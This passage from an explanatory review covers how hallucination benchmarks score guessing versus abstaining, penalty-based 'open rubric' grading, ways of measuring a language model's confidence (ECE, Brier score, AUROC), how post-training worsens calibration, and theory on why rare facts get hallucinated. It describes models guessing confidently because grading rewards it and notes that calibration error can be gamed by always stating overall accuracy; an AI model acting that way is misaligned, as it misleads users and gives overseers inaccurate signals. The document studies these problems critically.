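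A model can also have a low rate and still know little. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about a billion parameters. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. But it isn't among the top three on the index, and since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

The index has the opposite weakness, because it can rise a lot without a model becoming much better at refusing. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%, which implies that about 31% of its answers were wrong. Fable's index on the same questions is 43, which is 38 points higher. About 31 of those points come from more correct answers and only seven from fewer wrong ones. Fable also left about 9% of the questions unanswered or partly answered, compared with 33%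 for Claude 4.1 Opus.

A model that refused every question would score zero on the index. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first results, but it would now be far behind the leaders. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of zero.

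Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models in general have learned the public answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

When a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than refusing, as the one-in-ten guess showed. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that refusing is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

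They illustrate the consequence with two imaginary models that know exactly the same things. Model A admits when it is unsure, and Model B guesses. B will usually get a few guesses right and so score higher, although it gives its users many more false answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

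In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench for programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that contains some hallucinations.

The effect of scoring on models depends on how developers use the scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose training data and methods partly by their effect on leading benchmarks, so a technique that replaces wrong guesses with refusals will appear to make a model worse if it also removes a few lucky correct guesses. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it by changing the benchmarks and observing what developers do.

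### Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model how large the penalty is. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t, above which the model should answer. A correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns none, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points.

A model that has probability p of being right then expects to score:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

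Answering is worthwhile only if this expected score is greater than zero. Multiplying it by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The expected score is therefore positive when p is greater than t and negative when it is smaller.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2, but the *Nature* version has the correct figure.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. The AA-Omniscience index uses a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 50%. The half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest would lower the threshold to a third.

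Scoring two models' answers on AA-Omniscience v1.1 with different penalties shows how much the penalty matters. These scores are approximate because they use the shares of right and wrong answers calculated above.

| Threshold | Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −130 | 17 | 0 |

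Fable ranks first if errors carry no penalty, but it would score higher by refusing every question if each error lost nine points. The comparison is slightly unfair to both models, because the instructions in AA-Omniscience said only that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong. If the instructions had included a nine-point penalty, the models might have refused more often.

For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question itself, and they call this an open rubric. They tried it with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also tested a way to reduce hallucinations in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent.

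Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it improved every model's score at every penalty tested, although when there was no penalty the researchers changed the method so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. The result supports using open rubrics to judge such methods, but it doesn't show that developers would adopt such rubrics or that training would produce more honest models.

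### Objections to the remedy

Any single threshold is partly arbitrary, because a mistake about what an acronym stands for usually matters much less than one about how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and it is their main reason for stating the penalty. A model that refuses often and one that rarely refuses may each suit different uses, so if a test doesn't state its threshold, their ranking depends on a choice missing from the instructions. If the test states the threshold and varies it, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it refuses.

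Ordinary users don't attach penalties to their questions, though, so a model might learn to be careful only when the prompt states a scoring rule. Developers could put a threshold in the instructions a model receives before each conversation, but they would still have to choose its value. High scores on open-rubric tests wouldn't show how a model behaves when nobody mentions a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues would rather add stated penalties for wrong answers to the tests that developers already use than create more hallucination tests. A developer who improves on a hallucination test may lose points on many accuracy tests, and Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination benchmarks have struggled to attract attention. AA-Omniscience is a partial exception, since Artificial Analysis has included it in the general index it uses to rank models.

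Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search won't eliminate the problem by bringing accuracy close to 100%, because some questions will always be unanswerable. Search can also fail to find an answer, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess.

Changing the benchmarks may not be enough, because the rewards used in training can also favour confident answers, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes. A developer would have to change those as well. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that this can work, reporting that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy.

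Many answers also don't fit the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". A model can give a range, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means, and a long answer can contain both true and false statements. Kalai and colleagues concede that the three categories are a simplification, but consider them better than right and wrong alone. The scheme works best for short factual questions. Using it for a biography or a literature review would require a way to count the errors in each answer.

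The most serious difficulty is that a stated threshold helps only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models responded to the instructions by abstaining more as the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four had negative scores when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, and each would have done better by refusing every question. They answered too many questions on which their chance of being right was below the stated threshold.

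## Measuring how well stated confidence matches accuracy

To measure how well a model estimates its own chance of being right, an evaluator needs a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. Answers to short factual questions are usually easy to judge. The evaluator can get the confidence in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answer.

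### Four ways to get a confidence

A model gives every token it writes a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.85 here. Both calculations require access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes. Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but split the probability between them, so neither one's probability shows how strongly the model favours Paris.

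Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires only its text output, so the method works with any chatbot. Models tend to give high, round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the calibration error. Small models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

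The evaluator can also estimate confidence from how often repeated answers agree, as Agrawal and colleagues did with lists of authors. If seven answers out of ten name Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%. This method takes more computation and needs a way to group answers that mean the same thing. It also gives full confidence to any misconception that the model always repeats.

The remaining method, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its confidence. This avoids the problem of different wordings, because the reply is a single option, but it still requires access to token probabilities.

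Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was fairly well calibrated, and it improved further when the model also saw several of its other attempts at the same question. This helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

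### Confidence before and after answering

Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a model to predict, before trying, whether it could answer a question. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Asking the model for a percentage gave disappointing results in early experiments, so they trained it to make the prediction through an added output.

The model answered each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The trained model predicted well whether it would answer new trivia questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its predictions were often badly calibrated on other kinds of task. The predictions also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer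 correctly. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, this rose to 78%.

A model could make such predictions by estimating only how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, the researchers compared two models of the same size trained on different text. Each model's confidence was about 6 percentage points higher on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other could answer. The predictions therefore contained only a little information specific to each model.

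Pre-answer and post-answer confidence are estimates of different things. *CALIBER* (2026) writes them as

Pre-answer confidence = P(correct | question)

Post-answer confidence = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

If a model answers a question correctly in three attempts out of ten, its confidence before answering should be 30%. Its confidence after answering should ideally be higher for the three correct answers than for the seven wrong ones. Evaluators should therefore compare confidence before answering with the success rate over repeated attempts, and confidence after answering with whether that particular answer is correct.

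*Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a way to collect a model's confidence before and after it answers. The evaluator first asks the model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, then gives it the question again in a prompt that doesn't mention confidence. Finally, the evaluator shows the model the question and its answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared models' confidence before and after answering, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Post-answer confidence was better calibrated in nearly all settings and better at separating right from wrong answers, but the gains were generally modest. Pre-answer confidence is still useful because a system can use it to decide whether to search for information before it uses computation to generate an answer.

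Post-answer confidence also depends on whose answer the model seems to be judging. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models possible answers to multiple-choice questions, placing each answer in either the model's turn or the user's. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average and P(True) was 16 points higher. The researchers tried every option in both positions, so many of these "own" answers were ones the model wouldn't have chosen.

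### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers and 50% confidence in the other five, and three answers in each group are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps according to how many answers each bin contains:

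ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Accuracy is 60% in both bins, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0.1. Each bin contains half the answers, so the calibration error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.20.

The Brier score doesn't need bins. If p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

At 90% confidence, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. At 50%, every answer contributes 0.25. With three right and two wrong answers at 90% and five answers at 50%, the total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.90, and dividing by ten gives 0.29. Lower scores are better, so by this measure the model did worse than if it had given 50% to every answer, which would score 0.25.

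Agrawal and colleagues used AUROC to compare real and invented titles. It can also compare right and wrong answers, as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in six pairs, the wrong answer in another six, and the other twelve are ties. The AUROC is (6 + ½ × 12) / 24 = 0.50, the same as chance.

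The next table compares these results with two other ways of assigning confidence to ten answers, six of them right.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers and 50% on five, with three right in each group | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on the six right answers and 50% on the four wrong ones | 0.26 | 0.11 | 1 |

Giving every answer 60% confidence makes the calibration perfect but doesn't help a user find the mistakes. If the answers were references, the user would still have to look up all ten. The last row has the highest calibration error of the three, yet the user could find every mistake by checking only the four answers with 50% confidence.

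Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push its expected calibration error (ECE) towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. The Brier score is harder to exploit because it is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. But it combines calibration with discrimination, so a poor score doesn't show which is weak. AUROC measures discrimination and depends only on the order of the confidences, so it stays the same if a model inflates them all equally. Publishing both ECE and AUROC lets readers see whether a model is weak in calibration or discrimination.

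### Mistakes that distort the scores

Bins with few questions make a model look worse calibrated than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, just by chance. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about one point. ECE counts every gap as positive, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling out. Very wide bins make a model look better calibrated than it is. If all ten answers from the earlier ECE example go into one bin, the average confidence is 70% and the accuracy is 60%, so ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.10 even though the answers are the same.

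Comparing calibration error across domains of different difficulty is also misleading. A model that always states 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero on a test where it gets 80% right, and 0.30 on one where it gets 50% right. The model may look better at judging its own answers in the first domain, although it states the same confidence in both. Kale reduced this problem by choosing questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. This makes comparisons fairer, but the resulting error no longer measures the model's calibration on an ordinary mix of questions.

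Refusals create a different problem because they usually come without a stated confidence, so an evaluator may drop them. Suppose two models are asked 100 questions and state 90% confidence whenever they answer. Both get 54 of the 60 easier questions right. One refuses the 40 harder questions, while the other answers them and gets ten right. The first has a calibration error of zero on the questions it answered, and the second has an error of 0.26 on all 100. The first model may deserve credit for refusing, but its error would also be zero if it had answered only ten questions and got nine right. The evaluator should publish the share of questions each model refused, or require a best guess from both models and compare them on the same questions.

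The last common mistake is to rescale the confidences and test the result on the same answers. In the ten-answer example, setting every confidence to 60% gave a perfect score only because the evaluator already knew that six answers were right. Accuracy on new questions might be quite different, so the evaluator should choose the adjustment on one set of questions and test it on another.

### Rescaling confidence in a medical test

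*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-focused Jais, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions. It measured confidence as the probability each model assigned to its most likely option letter.

Both models were overconfident in both languages. Qwen gave more than 99% confidence to over two-thirds of the English questions and got about 66% of those right.

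Mariya corrected the confidences with temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two options, a temperature of 8.7 turns 99% confidence into about 63%. Mariya chose the temperature on half the questions, measured the error on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

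| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Scaling removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error, but the low AUROC scores show that Jais's confidence was still of little use. After scaling, 98% of its Arabic answers fell into two confidence bins averaging 27% and 33%, close to its overall accuracy. This is much like giving 60% to all ten answers in the earlier example. Scaling didn't cause the weak discrimination, because Mariya ranked answers by the gap between the scores of the model's top two options, and dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change that ranking.

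Keeping only the 20% of answers in which the model was most confident lowered Qwen's error rate in English from 43.9% to 9.8%. For Jais in Arabic, the error rate fell only from 69.2% to 54.3%.

The English and Arabic questions come from different exams and cover different subjects, so Mariya doesn't attribute the gap in calibration to language. Some of the highest-confidence bins are small. After scaling, Jais's top bin for English held only 61 answers. Jais got 79% of them right at an average confidence of 53%, so it was underconfident there. Its confidence was therefore more informative on these few answers than its overall AUROC suggests.

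### Why studies disagree about the best method

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that percentages stated by post-trained models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were usually better calibrated than probabilities taken from the models' output. Asking for a percentage often halved the calibration error. Later, however, Ni and colleagues found that stated confidence worked less well than token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that it worked less well than agreement among answers.

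Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. They tested each of five open models on four sets of questions.

The average token probability was 0.15 when the answers followed the question alone, and 0.73 when the same answers followed the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a percentage. The average AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the stated percentages. The choice of prompt therefore determined which method had the higher average AUROC. In eight of the 20 combinations, the better method changed and chance was an unlikely explanation.

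Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. Without that instruction, a model is probably more likely to begin with a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability even if the model would very likely give the same answer within a sentence.

Combining methods may work better than using one alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence, but combining repeated answers with stated confidence can help.

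### How post-training changes calibration

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* became the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem a year earlier in a model trained on human preferences. The same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected it on three tests, which suggests that training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature couldn't repair.

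More recent models show the same effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They tested the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that separates the user's words from the assistant's. The table shows calibration error, calculated from the probabilities of all four options.

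| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, calibration error rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.22 in the post-trained models using the chat format, although accuracy improved from 68% to 73%. Post-training accounted for most of the increase in error and the chat format for the rest. After post-training, the smaller model in each family had the higher error, nearly twice that of the larger model for Gemma and Qwen.

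Explicitly asking models for their confidence didn't solve the problem. In the chat format, the average calibration error was 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for stated percentages, compared with 0.10 and 0.39 in the base models. These errors are high partly because the models rated all four options, three of which were always wrong. For example, a model that gave 90% to every option would have an error of 0.65. The figures therefore reflect a tendency to endorse whatever answer is in the prompt, and they overstate the error to expect when a model rates only its chosen answer.

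*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast when it measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models post-trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, were not.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with how base models learn. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining should correct the mismatch. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Writing out intermediate steps first makes that harder, and even base models became poorly calibrated when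 they did so. Reinforcement learning optimises for reward and doesn't include the same correction. The researchers prove part of this argument and support the rest with experiments.

The rewards may also encourage overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that the programs that score answers during training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

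It is hard to tell how far this applies to the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Outsiders can measure a finished model's calibration, but they can't isolate the effect of post-training unless the developer also releases the base version.

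## Why calibration may differ between facts and arithmetic

A model can reliably give a stranger's date of birth only if its training text included it, but it can multiply two numbers that never appeared together in that text. It might therefore judge its own answers better in one domain than in the other, though it isn't obvious which. The best-known theoretical result explains why a model makes errors on some kinds of fact, but not whether its confidence will match its accuracy.

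### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. No rule predicts an arbitrary fact, such as what a person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can get a systematic fact, such as 17 < 252,395, right even if nobody has ever written it down, because it follows from a rule.

Their result covers arbitrary facts and base models. They assume ideal conditions, in which the training text has no mistakes, each document states at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. Even then, the training text will leave out some facts.

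The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953, estimates how often this happens. Removing one document from the training text removes its fact only if no other document states it. The share of documents whose fact appears exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next document will state a fact the model hasn't seen.

If that share is 20%, about 20% of the statements in new text will be ones the model hasn't seen, and a well-calibrated base model should produce unseen statements at least about that often. But it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces will be false.

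Kalai and Vempala turn this argument into a lower bound:

H ≥ M − C − 300 × F / W − 7 / √n

H is the hallucination rate, the share of the model's outputs that state something false. M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, the number of training documents. C measures how far the model departs from calibration, from 0 to 1. F is the number of true facts, and W is the number of plausible false statements of the same kind. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability.

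Suppose a million documents each give one person's full date of birth, and 200,000 of these dates appear only once. M is then 0.2, and C is 0 if the model is perfectly calibrated. If the birth years span a century, each person has one true date and about 36,500 false ones, so the third term is 300 / 36,500, or about 0.008. The last term is 7 / 1,000, or 0.007.

H ≥ 0.2 − 0 − 0.008 − 0.007 = 0.185

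At least 18.5% of the dates the model produces should be false, which is close to the 20% in the birthday example from Kalai and colleagues.

The third term matters when there are few possible wrong answers. If the documents gave only the day and month, each person would have 365 false dates and the term would be 300 / 365, or 0.82. The right-hand side would then be negative, so this version of the bound would guarantee nothing.

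The formula also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Dates of birth don't quite fit this assumption, because one known date rules out every other date for that person. Kalai and Vempala give another version of the bound that allows for such patterns, but its third term is larger.

*Innovation* (2026) divides the result into two claims. The first is that a calibrated model can't avoid hallucinating if enough facts are missing from its training text, and the second is that its hallucination rate will be close to the share of missing facts. The second claim needs some care, because the result only sets a minimum for the hallucination rate. A model that gave every possible statement the same probability would count as calibrated under one of Kalai and Vempala's definitions, yet almost everything it produced would be false. They also show that a calibrated model can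 come close to the minimum, so the minimum couldn't be much higher and still hold for all calibrated models.

Experiments support the general idea. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing how much of the training text was new changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the weight of each term varied greatly with the model and the data, so the bound predicts exact rates poorly. The same study reduced hallucination by making models favour facts they had learned well. This made them less calibrated, which raises C and so lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

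In this theory, calibration compares how often a model produces a statement with how often that statement occurs in real text, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with correctness. The bound therefore predicts more errors on rare facts, but not that the model will be overconfident in those answers.

### Published references and products of numbers

Kalai and Vempala name two kinds of fact that a model has no statistical reason to hallucinate. The first is facts that recur in the training text, and their example is published references. Authors want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on CVs, university web pages and several indexes. Few references should appear only once, apart from very recent ones.

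The bound therefore doesn't explain invented citations when a well-known work exists. In Naboulsi's study, models often fabricated a citation even when asked about a source that had been cited more than 1,000 times. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many references along with everything else in the training text. Another possible cause, which lies outside their theory, is the pressure to supply sources on request, which Naboulsi studied.

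Systematic facts are the other exception. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and nearly all of their products will be missing from any training text. If products were arbitrary, a model would have to guess almost every time, but one rule determines all of them. A model that learns to multiply can answer correctly for pairs it has never seen.

This means only that gaps in the training text don't make errors unavoidable. A model may still fail to learn the rule or make mistakes when applying it. Kalai and Vempala add that people often call such mistakes arithmetic or reasoning errors instead of hallucinations.

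Many real questions require both recall and calculation. To work out how old a composer was when an opera premiered, a model has to recall two dates and subtract one from the other. Even what someone ate for lunch can be predicted from a pattern if they eat the same thing in the same place every day.

### Possible causes of a difference in calibration

There are at least five reasons why a model's confidence might be more reliable for facts than for arithmetic, or the reverse, and each leads to a different prediction.

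| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Facts depend on memory and arithmetic on a rule | Confidence is least reliable on facts that training text rarely mentions, while in arithmetic it depends on the type of problem |
| Mathematical working can be checked | Confidence improves more after answering in mathematics than in factual recall |
| Errors build up over several steps | Overconfidence grows with the number of steps |
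| Developers train models on answers that a program can check | Mathematics and facts differ more in post-trained models than in base models |
| One set of questions is harder | The difference disappears when accuracy is the same |

Small error rates can compound over a long calculation. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting all 20 steps of a calculation right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If it used its 99% confidence in the last step as its confidence in the final answer, it would be overconfident by 17 percentage points.

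Training on checkable answers might teach a model to notice errors, or it might raise the model's confidence more than its accuracy. Several of these causes could operate at once, and some could cancel each other out.

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced CalibratedMath, a set of arithmetic tasks for studying stated confidence, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence along with its answer. The model became well calibrated and stayed moderately calibrated on question types that differed from its training examples. This suggests that a model can learn to express useful confidence about arithmetic, but CalibratedMath has no factual questions for comparison.

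### Confidence before and after answering

*Beyond Calibration*, by Sahil Kale, compares the domains directly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence before and after answering 750 trivia questions, 500 problems from the website Mathematics Stack Exchange and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
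| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Whether the models did better in trivia or mathematics depends on the measure. Both had a higher calibration error in mathematics, but GPT-5.4's confidence separated right from wrong answers better there, as did Claude's confidence after it had answered.

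Claude's results in mathematics fit the idea that a model can check its working. Its confidence predicted success no better than chance before it answered, but fairly well afterwards. GPT-5.4's results give much weaker support. Its calibration error fell in mathematics but not in trivia, while its AUROC rose by about the same small amount in both. In logic, where a model can also review its steps, Claude's confidence became less reliable after it answered.

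Another possible explanation is that the models could write no more than 450 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions. A model that later saw an unfinished solution could lower its confidence without finding an error in the mathematics. Trivia answers would rarely reach the limit.

Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for these two models, but it isn't independent confirmation. All 16 of its figures for facts and mathematics match those in the table after rounding, though two of its eight figures for logic differ. Yet the paper describes different sets of questions, with factual questions from three datasets instead of one and mathematics questions that are school and competition problems.

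*Beyond Calibration* reports that Claude has a Brier score of 0.119 and an AUROC of only 0.656 for trivia. Together, these scores imply that at least about 80% of its answers were right. This casts doubt on whether the questions put to GPT-5.4 and Claude followed the rule, mentioned earlier, that neither right nor wrong answers should exceed 65%.

The five open models that Kale tested provide separate evidence. The next table averages the published figures for each model.

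| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Before answering, these models were equally badly calibrated on facts and mathematics. After they answered, their AUROC rose more on facts than on mathematics in all five, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Kale's statement that mathematics showed the largest improvement therefore depends on the results from GPT-5.4 and Claude.

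This is also the closest thing to a comparison at equal accuracy. Under the 65% rule, a model can still get 35% right in one domain and 65% in another, so accuracy is only roughly matched.

### Local facts and kinds of error

Trivia questions tend to be about things that many texts mention. *Beyond Calibration* also includes 201 questions about local news in Marathi, a language of western India. One question is where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling in 2022.

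GPT-5.4's calibration error before answering was 0.421 on these questions, about twice its error on trivia. Claude's was 0.378, about five times its error on trivia. Translating the trivia questions into Marathi raised the error only to 0.205 for GPT-5.4 and 0.122 for Claude, so language wasn't the main problem.

We would expect this if confidence becomes less reliable as facts become rarer in the training text. But the local questions were probably also harder, and a model with the same high confidence on every question would show the same rise. Kale also cautions that the two sets of Marathi questions differ in other ways.

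The results on the local questions weaken the claim that confidence about facts hardly improves after answering. Calibration error fell by 0.134 for GPT-5.4 and 0.123 for Claude, more than for either model in mathematics. Gaps in a model's knowledge of a subject may affect its confidence only once it attempts an answer, even if it has no calculation to check.

Kale also had two people classify 200 wrong answers. Answers with invented facts or misused theorems had the highest average confidence, at 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. Answers with faulty reasoning had the lowest. This suggests that the models' confidence partly reflected how hard a problem was to reason through.

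The change in confidence did not differ reliably between types of error. If models found reasoning errors by checking their work, their confidence should have fallen most on those answers.

### Immediate answers and written working

Calibration may depend more on how a model reaches its answer than on the subject. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They sampled 50 answers to each question, measured the model's confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer, and checked whether that answer was right.

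Base models were well calibrated on both factual and mathematical questions when they answered immediately, so mathematics does not by itself make a model badly calibrated. Their calibration error was also unrelated to their accuracy, so differences in difficulty can't explain much of any gap in calibration between the two domains.

When the base models wrote out their working first, they became underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts went wrong. If six out of ten attempts reach the right answer and the other four reach different wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60% even though its chosen answer is correct.

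Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting, before the model starts writing, which answer it will give to a multi-step problem.

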